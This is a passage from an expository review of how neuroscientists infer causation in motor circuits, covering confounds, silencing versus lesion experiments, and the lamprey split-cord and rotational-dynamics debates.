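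Recording x and y for longer would only measure the correlation of 0.5 more precisely. Recording z would solve the problem, since the correlation disappears once z is subtracted from x and y. In an animal, though, unrecorded cells usually far outnumber recorded ones.

Some neurons that control breathing fire in time with locomotion. A physiologist who recorded only these neurons and the leg muscles could conclude that the neurons move the legs. Silencing the neurons would reveal the mistake, because the legs would keep moving.

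A weak correlation can mislead too. Animals use slow motor neurons for standing and walking and fast ones for sprinting and jumping. A physiologist who recorded from a fast motor neuron during a slow walk might find it silent and wrongly conclude that motor neurons have nothing to do with movement.

Some statistical methods use timing to infer the direction of influence. One of the most common, Granger causality, tests whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past than from its own past alone. Despite its name, the method doesn't solve the problem of the hidden cell, z. If z's spikes reach x 5 milliseconds before they reach y, x will help to predict y, and the analysis will show an influence from x to y that doesn't exist.

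In *Neural Network Connection Characteristics Between Motor Cortex and Spinal Cord*, Xi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used Granger causality and a related method for spikes on four rats trained to walk on their hind legs on a treadmill, with a jacket supporting the upper body. Among 33 neurons in the motor cortex and 27 in the spinal cord, they identified pairs that tended to fire in a consistent order, then the "hubs", a core of highly linked neurons that also link to each other. The spinal cord held 55% of the hubs at rest and 81% while the foot was on the ground. Xi and colleagues conclude that spinal hubs take on a dominant role during walking.

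They are also unusually clear about the limits of this result. A statistical link between two neurons does not establish a direct connection or rule out a common input to both. Because they manipulated nothing, the hubs could be a by-product of sensory signals or of the spinal pattern generator. Common input is a serious possibility, since a foot that bears weight sends signals from skin and muscle to many spinal neurons at once. The neurons also fired about 30 times as often in this phase as at rest, and links are generally easier to detect between cells that fire often. "Dominant role" is therefore best read as describing the statistics.

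### Necessity and sufficiency tests

In a necessity test, experimenters remove or silence a component and check whether the effect disappears. A sufficiency test involves activating the component to see whether the effect appears. Experimenters once relied on surgical lesions and electric currents for these tests. They can now also inject muscimol, a drug that activates the receptors for an inhibitory transmitter and so silences nearby neurons for a few hours. With optogenetics, they give neurons a light-sensitive protein and then use light to excite or silence them.

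David Ferrier, who mapped the cortex in the nineteenth century, argued that a patch of cortex is not necessarily a motor area just because stimulating it produces a movement. He suggested combining stimulation with lesions.

Physiologists had been using the term "command neuron" loosely for a cell that seemed to trigger a whole behaviour. In 1978 Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss proposed to reserve it for a cell whose firing, in its normal pattern, is both necessary and sufficient to start the behaviour, which made both tests part of the definition. In the long debate that followed, DiDomenico and Eaton objected in 1988 that the proposal equated the definition of a cause with the method for demonstrating one, and that the method let almost anything count as a behaviour. They regarded "necessary" and "sufficient" as interpretations of experimental results, not as basic truths about the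 nervous system.

Silva and Bickle's four conditions are the two tests, a strong correlation and consistency with earlier findings. Requiring several kinds of evidence helps rule out neurons that only correlate with a behavior. The breathing neurons, for example, correlate with locomotion but fail the necessity test. Consistency with earlier findings is the weakest condition, because a mistaken hypothesis can fit findings that rest on the same mistake.

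The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are also stronger than the experiments justify. In logic, x is necessary for y if y never occurs without x, and sufficient if y always occurs when x does. An experiment shows only what happened in particular animals, over a particular period, while the rest of the nervous system was in a particular state. When these tests go wrong, it is because of what the rest of the nervous system was doing.

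### When another route does the same job

Suppose that y fires whenever x1 or x2 is active, and that both normally are.

| Silenced | Does y fire? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes |
| x1 only | Yes |
| x2 only | Yes |
| Both | No |

Different components of a circuit can sometimes produce the same output, which is called degeneracy. If either of two cells can produce y, an experimenter who silences one at a time will find that neither is necessary, and may conclude that neither matters. The experimenter has to silence both to show that y depends on them. A nervous system can also create a second route after damage, since some synapses adjust within minutes to make up for a loss.

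The control of eye movements is a real example. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two areas of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Both connect directly to the circuits that drive the eye muscles, and stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. If a surgeon permanently removes one area, the animal has trouble moving its eyes only for a while, but if the surgeon removes both, the trouble persists. An experimenter who lesioned only the frontal eye field and tested the animal after it had recovered could have left that area out of the diagram.

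Silencing every pair of components soon becomes impractical, since ten components have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. A function might also have three routes, so that silencing any two would leave the third working. Experimenters therefore need a reason to suspect a particular partner, and anatomy often provides one, as the connections of the two eye-movement areas did. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, find these experiments hardest to interpret where a function is spread over a large network.

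A sufficiency test can hide the contribution of other cells. Parker describes a cell x1 that excites y both directly and through x2, x3 and x4. Suppose each of the four contributes 1 unit of excitation and y needs 4 units to fire. Stimulating x1 makes y fire, and silencing x1 stops it, so x1 passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. But if someone silences x2 while stimulating x1, y receives only 3 units and doesn't fire, so stimulating x1 is enough only when the other three cells are working.

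### When an effect cancels out or reverses

A cell can affect a behaviour by two routes that oppose each other. In another of Parker's examples, x2 inhibits both y1 and y2, and y2 in turn inhibits y1. With invented numbers for the firing rates, this becomes:

y2 = 5 − x2

y1 = 10 − x2 − y2

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y1 = 10 − x2 − (5 − x2) = 5, so the activity of x2 cancels out.

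| x2 | y2 | y1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

Silencing x2 removes its inhibition of both y1 and y2. y2 becomes more active and inhibits y1 more, which exactly cancels the direct effect of silencing x2 on y1. An experimenter who measured only y1 would see no change and could conclude that x2 has no influence, even though x2 directly inhibits y1. The experimenter could discover the mistake by recording y2, which changes whenever x2 does, or by holding y2 at, say, 3 while silencing x2, which makes y1 rise from 5 to 7.

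The cancellation also stops once y2 reaches zero, because a cell's firing rate cannot be negative. If x2 goes up to 7, y2 stays at 0 and y1 falls to 3. A strong stimulus would reveal an effect that silencing and mild stimulation both miss. Real circuits will seldom cancel this exactly, but a partial cancellation can look the same in a noisy recording.

Connections that form a loop cause a different problem. Parker describes simulations in which x1 excites both y1 and x2, and x2 inhibits y1. Without feedback, stimulating x2 lowers the activity of y1, as one would expect from an inhibitory cell. Parker then adds a connection through which y1 excites x1, and now stimulating x2 makes y1 oscillate:

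1. The extra inhibition from x2 lowers y1.
2. With y1 less active, x1 receives less excitation.
3. With x1 less active, x2 receives less excitation too, so it inhibits y1 less.
4. y1 recovers, excites x1 again, and the cycle repeats.

If y1 inhibits x1 instead, *removing* x2 produces the oscillation. In either case, an experimenter might classify x2 as part of a rhythm generator, although its only direct effect is to inhibit one cell. The effect of changing x2 depends on the wiring around it.

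The simulated x1 also excites another output cell, which plays no part in the behaviour and gets no input from x2, so that cell's activity changes too. Neurologists call such remote effects diaschisis when they follow damage to one part of the nervous system. These effects led Ferrier to place several functions in the wrong parts of the cortex. More precise tools do not remove the problem, since even a perfectly targeted change spreads through the cell's connections. Experimenters can now use light to pick out and stimulate single neurons in a living brain, yet Papaioannou and Medini (2022), in *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, warn that off-target effects can complicate the results.

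### Brief silencing and permanent damage

If remote effects fade with time, a brain area could look essential an hour after an experimenter silences it but dispensable a week after its removal. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found this pattern in rats and songbirds.

The rats had learned to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Each rat had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements to fill the gap. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after surgeons destroy the motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The injection affected a much smaller volume than the earlier lesions had. Even so, the rats timed far fewer presses correctly and their paw movements became disordered.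 The experimenters later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before.

In five other rats, pulses of light that excited the motor cortex also disrupted the lever presses, although they caused no visible movement at rest. Silencing and stimulation thus both suggested that the motor cortex mattered for the lever presses, although the rats could perform them without it.

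The researchers could look for the reason in zebra finches, because physiologists have mapped the birds' song circuit well. An area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is essential for song and is thought to set its timing. Five birds that lost Nif on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled a young bird's babbling. Birds that have lost HVC sing in much the same way. Muscimol injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC is unlikely to explain the result.

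Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side. In four of the 11 birds, the lesion destroyed more than 80% of Nif. The spontaneous activity of HVC in those four fell sharply, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours (the time it took for roughly 63% of the loss to reverse). The birds started singing again after about an hour, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. Their song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song was back to normal by the third. Across all 11 birds, HVC's activity changed more when the lesion had destroyed more of Nif.

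So silencing Nif disrupts the song by temporarily disabling HVC. Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC recovers through homeostasis, in which neurons that receive too little input become easier to excite. In their computer model, when a chain of neurons lost its outside input, activity often stopped partway through the chain, then recovered as each neuron lowered its threshold. The model also predicted that songs would slow down and break off early just after the lesion, and both happened. This supports homeostasis but doesn't exclude other mechanisms.

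Learning a new way to do the task, the usual explanation for recovery after a lesion, can't account for these results, because the rats had no chance to practise between surgery and test, and the birds with lesions on both sides hadn't sung. The evidence for the rats is weaker in one respect, because nobody has mapped the circuit that stores their skill. The claim that muscimol disturbed some other area therefore rests partly on the analogy with the birds.

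Otchy and colleagues distinguish permissive from instructive roles. A circuit is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the circuit's activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. It is instructive if it supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, and the motor cortex for practised lever presses. Both may be instructive during learning, since rats need the motor cortex to learn the presses and young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation. Silencing a circuit cannot distinguish the two roles, because the behaviour fails in either case.

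A week before this paper appeared, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) had argued instead, in *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, that sudden silencing is a better test than a lesion, because a lesion gives the animal time to find a way round the damage. They trained mice to reach for a food pellet, then used light to silence the cortex suddenly. The mice failed to start the reach or froze partway through it.

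Both arguments have merit, because silencing acts before the brain can compensate but also before downstream areas have adjusted to the missing input. The finches show that the second problem is real, but not that it explains the frozen reaches. Mice might need the cortex to grasp a pellet even though rats don't need it to press a lever. A lesion study of the same reach, with no practice between surgery and test, would be more informative than either argument. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that the two methods gave different results, because the brain operates on several timescales and any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

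The size and duration of the disturbance also matter. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, a later study, researchers shone light for 200 milliseconds on the endings of Nif's axons in HVC while four finches sang. The light had changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds, but it didn't measurably alter the song. Muscimol acts on Nif itself and for far longer, so the two results can both be right. HVC may keep working through a brief disturbance of this input but fail when the input is missing for longer.

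### Silencing one side or both

Nuo Li and colleagues studied two areas of the mouse brain that do back each other up. A mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks left or right for water, depending on where the pole was. During the wait, neurons in a part of the premotor cortex called ALM fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. The researchers call this difference selectivity, and it amounts to a memory of the plan. Each hemisphere has an ALM, and a thick bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum connects the two.

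In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence much of ALM for part of the wait. When they silenced one side, its selectivity returned quickly after the light went off, but when they silenced both sides, it did not return. They also cut the corpus callosum and found that each hemisphere could still hold a plan by itself. But a silenced side no longer recovered after the cut, according to *Mouse study shows how fault tolerance works in the brain* (Yirka, 2016).

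*Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, a follow-up by Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), shows how little silencing only one side of the frontal cortex can reveal. Over 79 sessions, 27 mice chose correctly in 83.9% of normal trials and 77.3% of trials with one side silenced (guessing would give 50%). In the silenced trials, average selectivity had recovered to 2.24 spikes a second by the end of the wait, compared with 2.87 in normal trials.

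A researcher might have concluded from that drop of less than seven percentage points that ALM contributes little to the plan. Silencing both sides at once, with no one-sided test, would have suggested that ALM is essential, but not shown that either half can hold the plan alone. Comparing the two results shows that the halves hold copies of the same information. Permanently removing one side could not have shown that the other side restores a lost copy, because the removed tissue could not recover or be recorded.

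Silencing both sides might still have a permissive effect, like silencing Nif, because losing so much cortex at once could disturb other areas that hold the plan. The recovery after one-sided silencing makes this less likely. The activity that returned was specific to the direction the mouse had planned, and it returned only if the other half of ALM was intact and connected. A general loss of excitation wouldn't explain why the original plan came back.

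Chen and colleagues also found that the average hid large differences between mice. In some mice, each side kept its selectivity while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side eliminated selectivity on the right, but silencing the right barely affected the left. These mice recovered poorly after the left side was silenced.

The imbalance seems to come from the task. The mice felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right became the leading side. Whether one half of ALM passes a necessity test therefore depends on the individual mouse and what it has learned.

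### Whether passing both tests explains the behaviour

Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that a behaviour remains unexplained even if a study avoids all these errors and the circuit passes both tests in every animal, because "to intervene is not to explain." Suppose a cat chases a mouse whenever an experimenter activates certain neurons and stops when the experimenter silences them. The experimenter has learned how to start and stop a chase, but not what a chase is, how the cat adjusts its path as the mouse turns, or why it chases the mouse at all.

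Part of the objection concerns the word "sufficient". Gomez-Marin borrows an example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in which Mrs Smith turns a switch and the lights go on. Turning the switch is enough only if the bulb, the wiring and the power station all work, but people rarely list these conditions because they take them for granted. Similarly, activating a circuit is enough *for the experimenter*, who can rely on the rest of the cat to work. The example of the four cells that together excite y illustrates the same point with numbers.

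Gomez-Marin also complains that neuroscientists define behaviour too casually. If anything measurable counts as a behaviour, researchers will find necessary and sufficient circuits for ill-defined things. Gomez-Marin argues that more data won't help, and quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote in 1976 that even a complete wiring diagram with a record of every spike would not amount to understanding, because nobody could hold so much detail in mind. Dawkins pointed out that biologists had worked out the major principles of genetics from breeding results long before anyone knew the structure of a gene. Gomez-Marin wants a similar search for principles of behaviour. One candidate is that animals act to control what they perceive, so they push back against disturbances, including those an experimenter causes.

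Interventionists such as Woodward, who tie explanation to knowing which changes would alter an outcome and how, can accept much of this. Switching a circuit fully on and fully off tests only two settings of one component, which makes it about the least informative intervention, so they would do more interventions and vary them. In the example with x2, y1 and y2, silencing x2 reveals nothing. But someone who knows the two equations can say what y1 will do if x2 doubles, if y2 dies, or if both happen, and why silencing x2 has no effect. That person has an explanation of y1's activity, and the equations can only be tested by intervening.

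The reply answers the slogan but not the complaint about behaviour. Interventions did explain something in the crab neurons wired into an artificial half-centre, where shifting one voltage showed what ended each burst, and in the mouse cortex, where combining silencing and cutting revealed a backup copy. In both cases the researchers had a specific idea about how the parts might work together and chose interventions whose results would differ if the idea were wrong. They had also defined what they wanted to explain, a rhythm in one case and a remembered choice in the other. Without that, "necessary and sufficient" can be a fair summary of an experiment that leaves the circuit's causal role unknown.

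### Checks for a reader

Someone reading a claim that a circuit causes a behaviour can go through these questions in order:

1. **What did the researchers measure?** A drop in correct lever presses could mean a lost skill, but also weakness, drowsiness or a lack of thirst. Look for a control task that needs the same muscles and motivation.
2. **Did they change anything, or only record?** If they only recorded, think of what could drive both signals, such as a sensory input, a shared rhythm or the animal's own movement.
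3. **Did the manipulation hit its target and nothing else?** Look for recordings from the target itself and for control injections nearby. One common way of silencing mouse cortex with light can affect neurons at least 1.7 millimetres away.
4. **What happened in the areas downstream?** If nobody recorded there, the silenced area may have been permissive.
5. **How long after the manipulation did they test the animal?** An effect that appears at once and fades without practice suggests a remote disturbance. If the animal did practise, it may have learned another way to do the task.
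6. **If silencing had no effect, did they silence the likely partner as well?** The matching area in the other hemisphere is often the first candidate. Check too whether another cell changed in a way that could have cancelled the effect.
7. **If stimulation produced the behaviour, was the stimulation realistic?** Compare it with the firing that the researchers recorded during natural behaviour, and ask which other cells had to be working.
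8. **Do individual animals match the average?** A moderate average effect can come from a large effect in half the animals and none in the rest.
9. **Can the researchers predict the result of an intervention they haven't tried?** A prediction for half-strength silencing, or for silencing two components together, requires an idea of what the circuit does. If they can only predict that silencing it again will have the same effect, they have shown causal relevance and no more.

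## Testing whether the mapped spinal network produces swimming

Physiologists can test the 1987 diagram of the lamprey's swimming circuit by separating the left and right halves of the spinal cord. In the diagram, the rhythm depends on inhibitory interneurons that cross between the halves, so each half should then lose the rhythm. In Grillner's later account, excitatory interneurons on each side generate the bursts, so each half should keep producing them.

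The result shows what the network's basic unit is. If one half can produce the rhythm, the unit is a group of cells on one side, and the main question is how that group starts and stops a burst. If it can't, the smallest working unit is a left-right pair, and someone who studied only one side would miss the mechanism. Several laboratories have done the experiment, but they disagree about what it showed.

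### Splitting the isolated cord

Some early attempts used strychnine, a poison that blocks glycine, the transmitter of the inhibitory crossing cells. In *Endogenous activation of glycine and NMDA receptors in lamprey spinal cord*, Alford and Williams (1989) found that the left and right sides then burst together instead of alternating, at every dose they tried. This suggests that the rhythm survives without crossed inhibition, but strychnine doesn't test crossed inhibition alone. It blocks almost all inhibition in the cord, including inhibition within each side, and in other experiments it sped up the rhythm and finally abolished it. It also doesn't block the excitatory cells that cross the midline, so the two sides may still be exciting each other.

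Buchanan (1999), in *Commissural Interneurons in Rhythm Generation and Intersegmental Coupling*, cut the connections instead. He took pieces of cord, typically 22 segments long, split about 40% of each piece down the midline and added NMDA or a closely related compound to start fictive swimming. In the split part, the rhythm was clear next to the intact cord but faded out within about five segments. He then cut across one side to free that half completely, and the swimming rhythm disappeared in all 19 half-cords he tested. Thirteen had no detectable rhythm, and the other six had a weak one of about 5 bursts a second, compared with an average of about 1.4 in the same cords before the cut.

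Buchanan didn't count this fast rhythm as swimming. A similar ripple sometimes appears inside the bursts of an intact cord, and he suggested that it might come from the membranes of the motor neurons.

Cangiano and Grillner reached the opposite conclusion in 2003 and 2005. They also split isolated cords, and each half produced regular bursts, both with an excitatory chemical in the bath and after brief electrical stimulation without one. When they cut the crossed connections gradually, the bursts came faster with each cut, until the last one left two halves that burst independently. They cite this smooth change as their main evidence that the bursts in the half-cord are linked to swimming in the whole one.

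In the half-cord, Cangiano and Grillner found that each active neuron fired only one spike per burst. They concluded that crossed inhibition normally slows the rhythm and helps cells fire several spikes per cycle. This difference weakens the argument from continuity. A burst in which each cell fires once can end because every cell has fired, whereas a longer burst needs something to stop the cells from firing again, so half-cords may not show what ends a burst in a swimming lamprey.

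The two laboratories may well have seen the same rhythm. The bursts came about 5 times a second in Buchanan's six half-cords and about 6 times a second in Cangiano and Grillner's. Buchanan treated them as a by-product, while Cangiano and Grillner treated them as the swimming network running fast. Recordings from partly split cords could help to show which interpretation is right. If the fast bursts are already present there alongside the slower swimming rhythm, the slow rhythm can't simply have sped up to become the fast one.

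### Splitting the cord of a swimming animal

Messina, McClellan and colleagues ran the test in whole animals in *Elimination of Left-Right Reciprocal Coupling in the Adult Lamprey Spinal Cord*. They anaesthetised adult lampreys, split the front part of the cord from about 13% to 35% of body length, and glued the wound shut. After the animals recovered, the experimenters pinched or shocked the front of the head, so that the command to swim reached the cord from the brain. Fine wires in the muscles recorded muscle activity.

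While the intact rear cord was still attached, 21 animals swam with alternating bursts even beside the split, and the bursts travelled from front to back as usual. The animals were slower than normal and steered badly. In another ten, the rear of the body alternated but the front rarely did.

The experimenters then cut across the cord at the rear end of the split in 17 animals. This left two front halves, each connected to the brain but not to the intact cord behind. The halves no longer produced coordinated swimming bursts. In about 70% of the trials with a lasting response, the muscles contracted steadily or without any pattern. In the other 30%, they produced brief "burstlets", on average about 25 a second and sometimes more than 50. The crosswise cut alone can't explain the loss of swimming bursts, because lampreys with only that cut still produce the swimming rhythm in front of it.

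Messina and colleagues argue that the burstlets are not swimming, partly because they are so fast. In normal swimming, each burst takes up a fairly constant share of the cycle at any speed, but the burstlets' share often changed with speed. The burstlets usually lacked the head-to-tail delay, and sometimes appeared at one point on the body while muscle a few segments away on the same side was nearly silent. Before the crosswise cut, they appeared on top of swimming bursts and also without them, which suggests a separate mechanism.

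Their computer model assumes that each side of the cord is an oscillator that can run alone, although the experimenters reject that idea. The model reproduced many of the changes that followed the midline split, but it couldn't reproduce the loss of rhythm after the crosswise cut, because its halves never stop oscillating.

### The exchange of 2018

In a commentary the following year, Cangiano and Grillner wrote that these results were compatible with their own. They said that an animal obviously needs both sides of the cord to swim, but that all 17 animals had produced some rhythmic bursts with half a cord. McClellan (2018) answered them point by point in *Response*.

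Cangiano and Grillner disagreed with McClellan about which preparation is more natural. They consider the isolated cord cleaner, because erratic contractions in a whole animal send back sensory signals that could disturb the rhythm. McClellan answered that swimming normally starts with a command from the brain, whereas Cangiano and Grillner had stimulated the surface of the cord with 33 pulses a second. An isolated half-cord is good for testing whether the cells *can* burst, but a whole animal is better for testing whether they do so when the brain sends the command to swim.

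Cangiano and Grillner also suspected damage, since Messina and colleagues had used a thicker blade than theirs. McClellan replied that only the blade's tip had cut the cord, and that Cangiano and Grillner had made about 35% of their own 2003 splits with a blunter needle without reporting any difference. In any case, the split stretch had joined in swimming while the rear cord was attached. Cangiano and Grillner thought that the intact rear cord had driven it. McClellan doubted this, because the front muscles had their bursts of activity before the rear ones.

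Buchanan sides with McClellan on the main question, but he had concluded from his own experiments that intact cord imposes its rhythm on a split stretch next to it. If that happened in Messina's animals, the rhythm in the split cord shows that the motor neurons survived the cut, but not that a local rhythm generator did. However, the influence of the intact cord faded within about five segments in Buchanan's isolated preparations, and the main recording site in Messina's animals was roughly ten segments in front of the intact cord. So the split halves were probably doing more than passing on a rhythm, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

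The largest disagreement was over what counts as locomotor activity. Cangiano and Grillner described the burstlet frequencies as "somewhat higher" than theirs, and suggested that the brain was adding drive to halves that were already very excitable. McClellan's comparison makes this hard to accept:

| Preparation | Average bursts per second | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lamprey, normal swimming | about 4 | about 6 |
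| Isolated half-cord (Cangiano and Grillner) | about 6 | 12–15 |
| Half-cord in a whole animal (Messina and colleagues) | about 25 | over 60 |

McClellan also pointed out that Cangiano and Grillner had not reported the head-to-tail delay in their half-cords or the share of the cycle that each burst occupied. This seems to me the most useful criticism in the exchange, because those two measurements are a large part of why researchers accept an isolated cord's rhythm as fictive swimming, and a half-cord's rhythm should meet the same standard.

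Finally, they disagreed about whether the lesion had changed the cells. Cangiano and Grillner reported that a half-cord bursts immediately after the cut, too soon for slow changes. McClellan thought the halves were probably at their most excitable then, and cited a 2010 study by Hoffman and Parker in which lesioning altered the properties of half-cord networks. This is diaschisis again, and it weakens both sides' conclusions, because an altered half-cord might burst even if a healthy one wouldn't, or fail to produce swimming activity even if it contains a working generator.

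Nobody in the exchange disputes that half a lamprey spinal cord can produce rhythmic bursts, but these bursts have not been shown to be swimming. The necessary measurements are missing for the bursts at 6 per second, and measurements of the bursts at 25 per second don't match swimming. The smallest unit known to produce the full swimming pattern is still a left-right pair.

### Other evidence for and against half-centres

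Experimenters can also weaken the crossed connections without cutting them. Buchanan and McPherson filled crossing interneurons on one side of the lamprey cord with a dye that disabled the cells when exposed to laser light. Bursts on the other side grew longer and the pauses between them shorter, and in some cases the rhythm stopped. One would expect this if inhibition from the crossing cells normally ends each burst.

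A study of frog tadpoles may explain some of the conflicting results. In *Fast Silencing Reveals a Lost Role for Reciprocal Inhibition in Locomotion*, Moult, Cottrell and Li (2013) rapidly silenced one side of the tadpole's cord and hindbrain, and activity on the other side soon stopped too. They traced this to the loss of crossed inhibition. Yet when they blocked inhibition with drugs, the rhythm returned after about 23 minutes. A researcher who tested the network an hour later could have concluded that it had never needed inhibition. Late testing could mislead in the same way in finches, whose song is normal two days after the loss of Nif. This explanation doesn't fit the lamprey neatly if its half-cords really do burst straight after the cut.

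In newborn rats and mice, half a lumbar cord bursts rhythmically when experimenters add drugs. But when Cowley and colleagues activated the newborn rat's cord through the pathways from the brain, the crossed connections seemed critical. Drugs do not always make the halves look independent, however, since Buchanan's half-cords lost the swimming rhythm in a bath of the drug NMDA.

The answer may also differ between species. In crayfish and in *Clione*, a swimming sea snail, the left and right modules work separately, while in the leech they act as one unit. The turtle's hip flexors can burst rhythmically while the extensors stay silent, which suggests that the flexor side doesn't need the extensor side to be active. However, the interneurons that drive the extensor motor neurons may still be active when those motor neurons are silent.

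### How far fictive locomotion stands for swimming

Most of this evidence comes from fictive locomotion, so its value depends on how closely the fictive rhythm resembles that of real swimming. The standard comparison of the two in the lamprey is a 1984 study by Wallén and Williams. Parker and Srivastava point out that this study used only the stretches of recording that "appeared least variable". They add that fictive swimming is often irregular, and that experimenters tend to search their data for regular stretches or try new preparations until one produces a regular rhythm.

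The match is still informative when data are selected this way, because it shows that an isolated cord can produce bursts with the right timing, even if only some of the time. But selected stretches can't show how reliable the rhythm is, and a study that counts regularity as a sign of health will tend to discard evidence of irregularity. Messina and colleagues also selected their data. After the midline split, they analysed only swimming cycles in which the bursts had clear beginnings and ends, and they measured burstlets only where at least three came in a row.

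Real locomotion may not be very regular either. The time between a healthy person's strides fluctuates, and these fluctuations are correlated over hundreds of strides. The correlation disappears when people walk to a metronome. Parker and Srivastava therefore ask whether a very regular fictive rhythm is a sign that the cord has lost something. An isolated cord receives no input from the brain or the senses, and it sits in a constant concentration of a chemical that neurons would normally release at particular times and places. In the lamprey, fictive swimming is more variable when the brain is still attached. When NMDA drives the swimming, it also responds less to signals from the senses and the brain.

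A rhythm in a drug bath is good evidence that the cells can produce it, but weaker evidence that they do so in a swimming animal. This point is enough for judging the split-cord experiments, where the argument is over a capacity that may appear only in certain conditions. The further suggestion that the regular rhythm is abnormal is speculative.

### Recording many spinal neurons at once

Both sides of the lamprey dispute assume that the swimming network consists of two alternating groups. Lindén, Petersen and colleagues challenged this picture for limbed animals in *Movement is governed by rotational population dynamics in spinal motor networks* (2021; final version in *Nature*, 2022). They recorded from many neurons at once in the lumbar cord of turtles. The neurons were active at all phases of the cycle rather than in two alternating groups, and some reached their peak as activity switched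 from one muscle group to the other.

They call this pattern rotation, after a way of plotting the data. The firing rates of all the recorded neurons at one moment are the coordinates of a single point. As the rates change, the point moves, and during a repeated movement it traces a closed path.

The shape of the path depends on when the neurons fire. In a simple case, neuron i fires most at phase φᵢ of the cycle, and its rate, measured from its average, is

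rᵢ(t) = cos(ωt − φᵢ) = cos φᵢ cos ωt + sin φᵢ sin ωt

where ω sets the speed of the cycle. Every neuron's activity is then a mixture of two patterns, cos ωt and sin ωt. If all the neurons peak at either 0° or 180°, sin φᵢ is zero for each of them and only one pattern remains, so the point moves back and forth along a line. If their peaks are spread evenly round the cycle, both patterns matter equally and the point goes round in a circle.

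| Phases at which equal numbers of neurons peak | Variance in each pattern | Ratio | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 180° | 100% and 0% | Infinite | Line |
| 30°, 150°, 210°, 330° | 75% and 25% | 3 | Narrow ellipse |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 50% and 50% | 1 | Circle |

Lindén and colleagues found that a wider loop went with a stronger intended muscle force, and that disturbing the path could change the movement. In *Neural Manifolds in Spinal Networks That Orchestrate Movement*, Rune Berg, one of those colleagues, also points out that a walking cat that spots a mouse can freeze at any point in its stride and hold the posture. Berg doubts that a system with only two phases could do this. A defender of half-centres could answer that a separate circuit might hold the posture while the pattern generator stops.

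Wimalasena and colleagues later reported rotation in the spinal cord of cats, and Fan and colleagues reported it in mice. Refy, Perlmutter and colleagues (2026), in *Spinal cord population activity lacks rotational dynamics during an alternating isometric task*, suspected that the movements in all these studies had produced the rotation, because scratching and walking use several joints in sequence. If neurons merely follow the muscles at each joint, their activity will peak at different points in the cycle, however the rhythm is generated.

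Refy and colleagues therefore analysed recordings from monkeys that pushed alternately in two directions with the wrist held still. The largest pattern in the activity had 3.29 and 2.29 times the variance of the second largest in the spinal cords of two monkeys, and 1.42 times in the motor cortex of a third. Most of the spinal neurons they analysed fired during pushes in one direction or the other, while the cortical neurons peaked at times spread throughout the cycle.

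The difference is clear for only one of the two monkeys with spinal recordings. For the other, the uncertainty range was 1.65 to 3.10, which overlaps the cortical range of 1.14 to 1.86, and the two largest patterns accounted for only 36% of the variance. The task is also a poor test of a pattern generator, because the monkeys held each push for about a second and the task required no rhythm. The study makes it less likely that spinal neurons rotate in every task, but it does not show what they do during walking or swimming.

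### Whether alternation and rotation are rivals

As descriptions of activity, alternation and rotation can both be true of one circuit. Wandler, Lemberger and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated spinal locomotor network dynamics emerge from cell-type-specific connectivity patterns*, built a model of a swimming animal's cord that shows how. In the simplest version, every unit receives the same steady drive D and can only inhibit others. The firing rate of unit i follows

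τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + [D − Σ rⱼ]₊

where τ sets how fast the unit responds, the sum runs over the units that inhibit it, and the brackets with a plus sign turn any negative value into zero. No unit can burst or tire by itself.

The rhythm comes entirely from the choice of connections. Each unit inhibits units that should be active roughly 0.3 to 0.8 of a cycle away from it. If the body has 30 segments and carries one wave, a unit inhibits its counterpart on the opposite side, half a cycle away, and a unit ten segments further back on its own side, a third of a cycle away, but not its immediate neighbour. Under steady drive, left and right alternate in every segment while a wave of activity travels from head to tail.

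Recordings from a single segment of this model would show two alternating groups of cells, and the path would be a line, whereas recordings pooled from all 30 segments would show peaks at every phase, and the path would be a circle. Laboratories may therefore disagree partly because they sample different cells. This probably doesn't fully explain the turtle results, since those recordings come only from the lumbar region. Even in the lamprey, physiologists had long known of cells that don't fit into two groups. *How does the Lamprey Central Nervous System make the Lamprey Swim?*, a review from the 1980s, mentions many cells whose phases vary over the entire swimming cycle.

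The explanations behind the two descriptions do compete. A point that moves back and forth along a line passes through the middle in both directions, so its position there doesn't determine where it will go next. Something else must determine which half of the circuit is about to stop firing. In a half-centre that switches by release, this is fatigue, which builds up inside the cells or synapses and doesn't appear in a plot of firing rates. In Lindén and colleagues' proposed theory, it is the activity of other neurons in the network, which fire at the phases in between. Adding fatigue to the plot as an extra coordinate turns the half-centre's path into a loop too.

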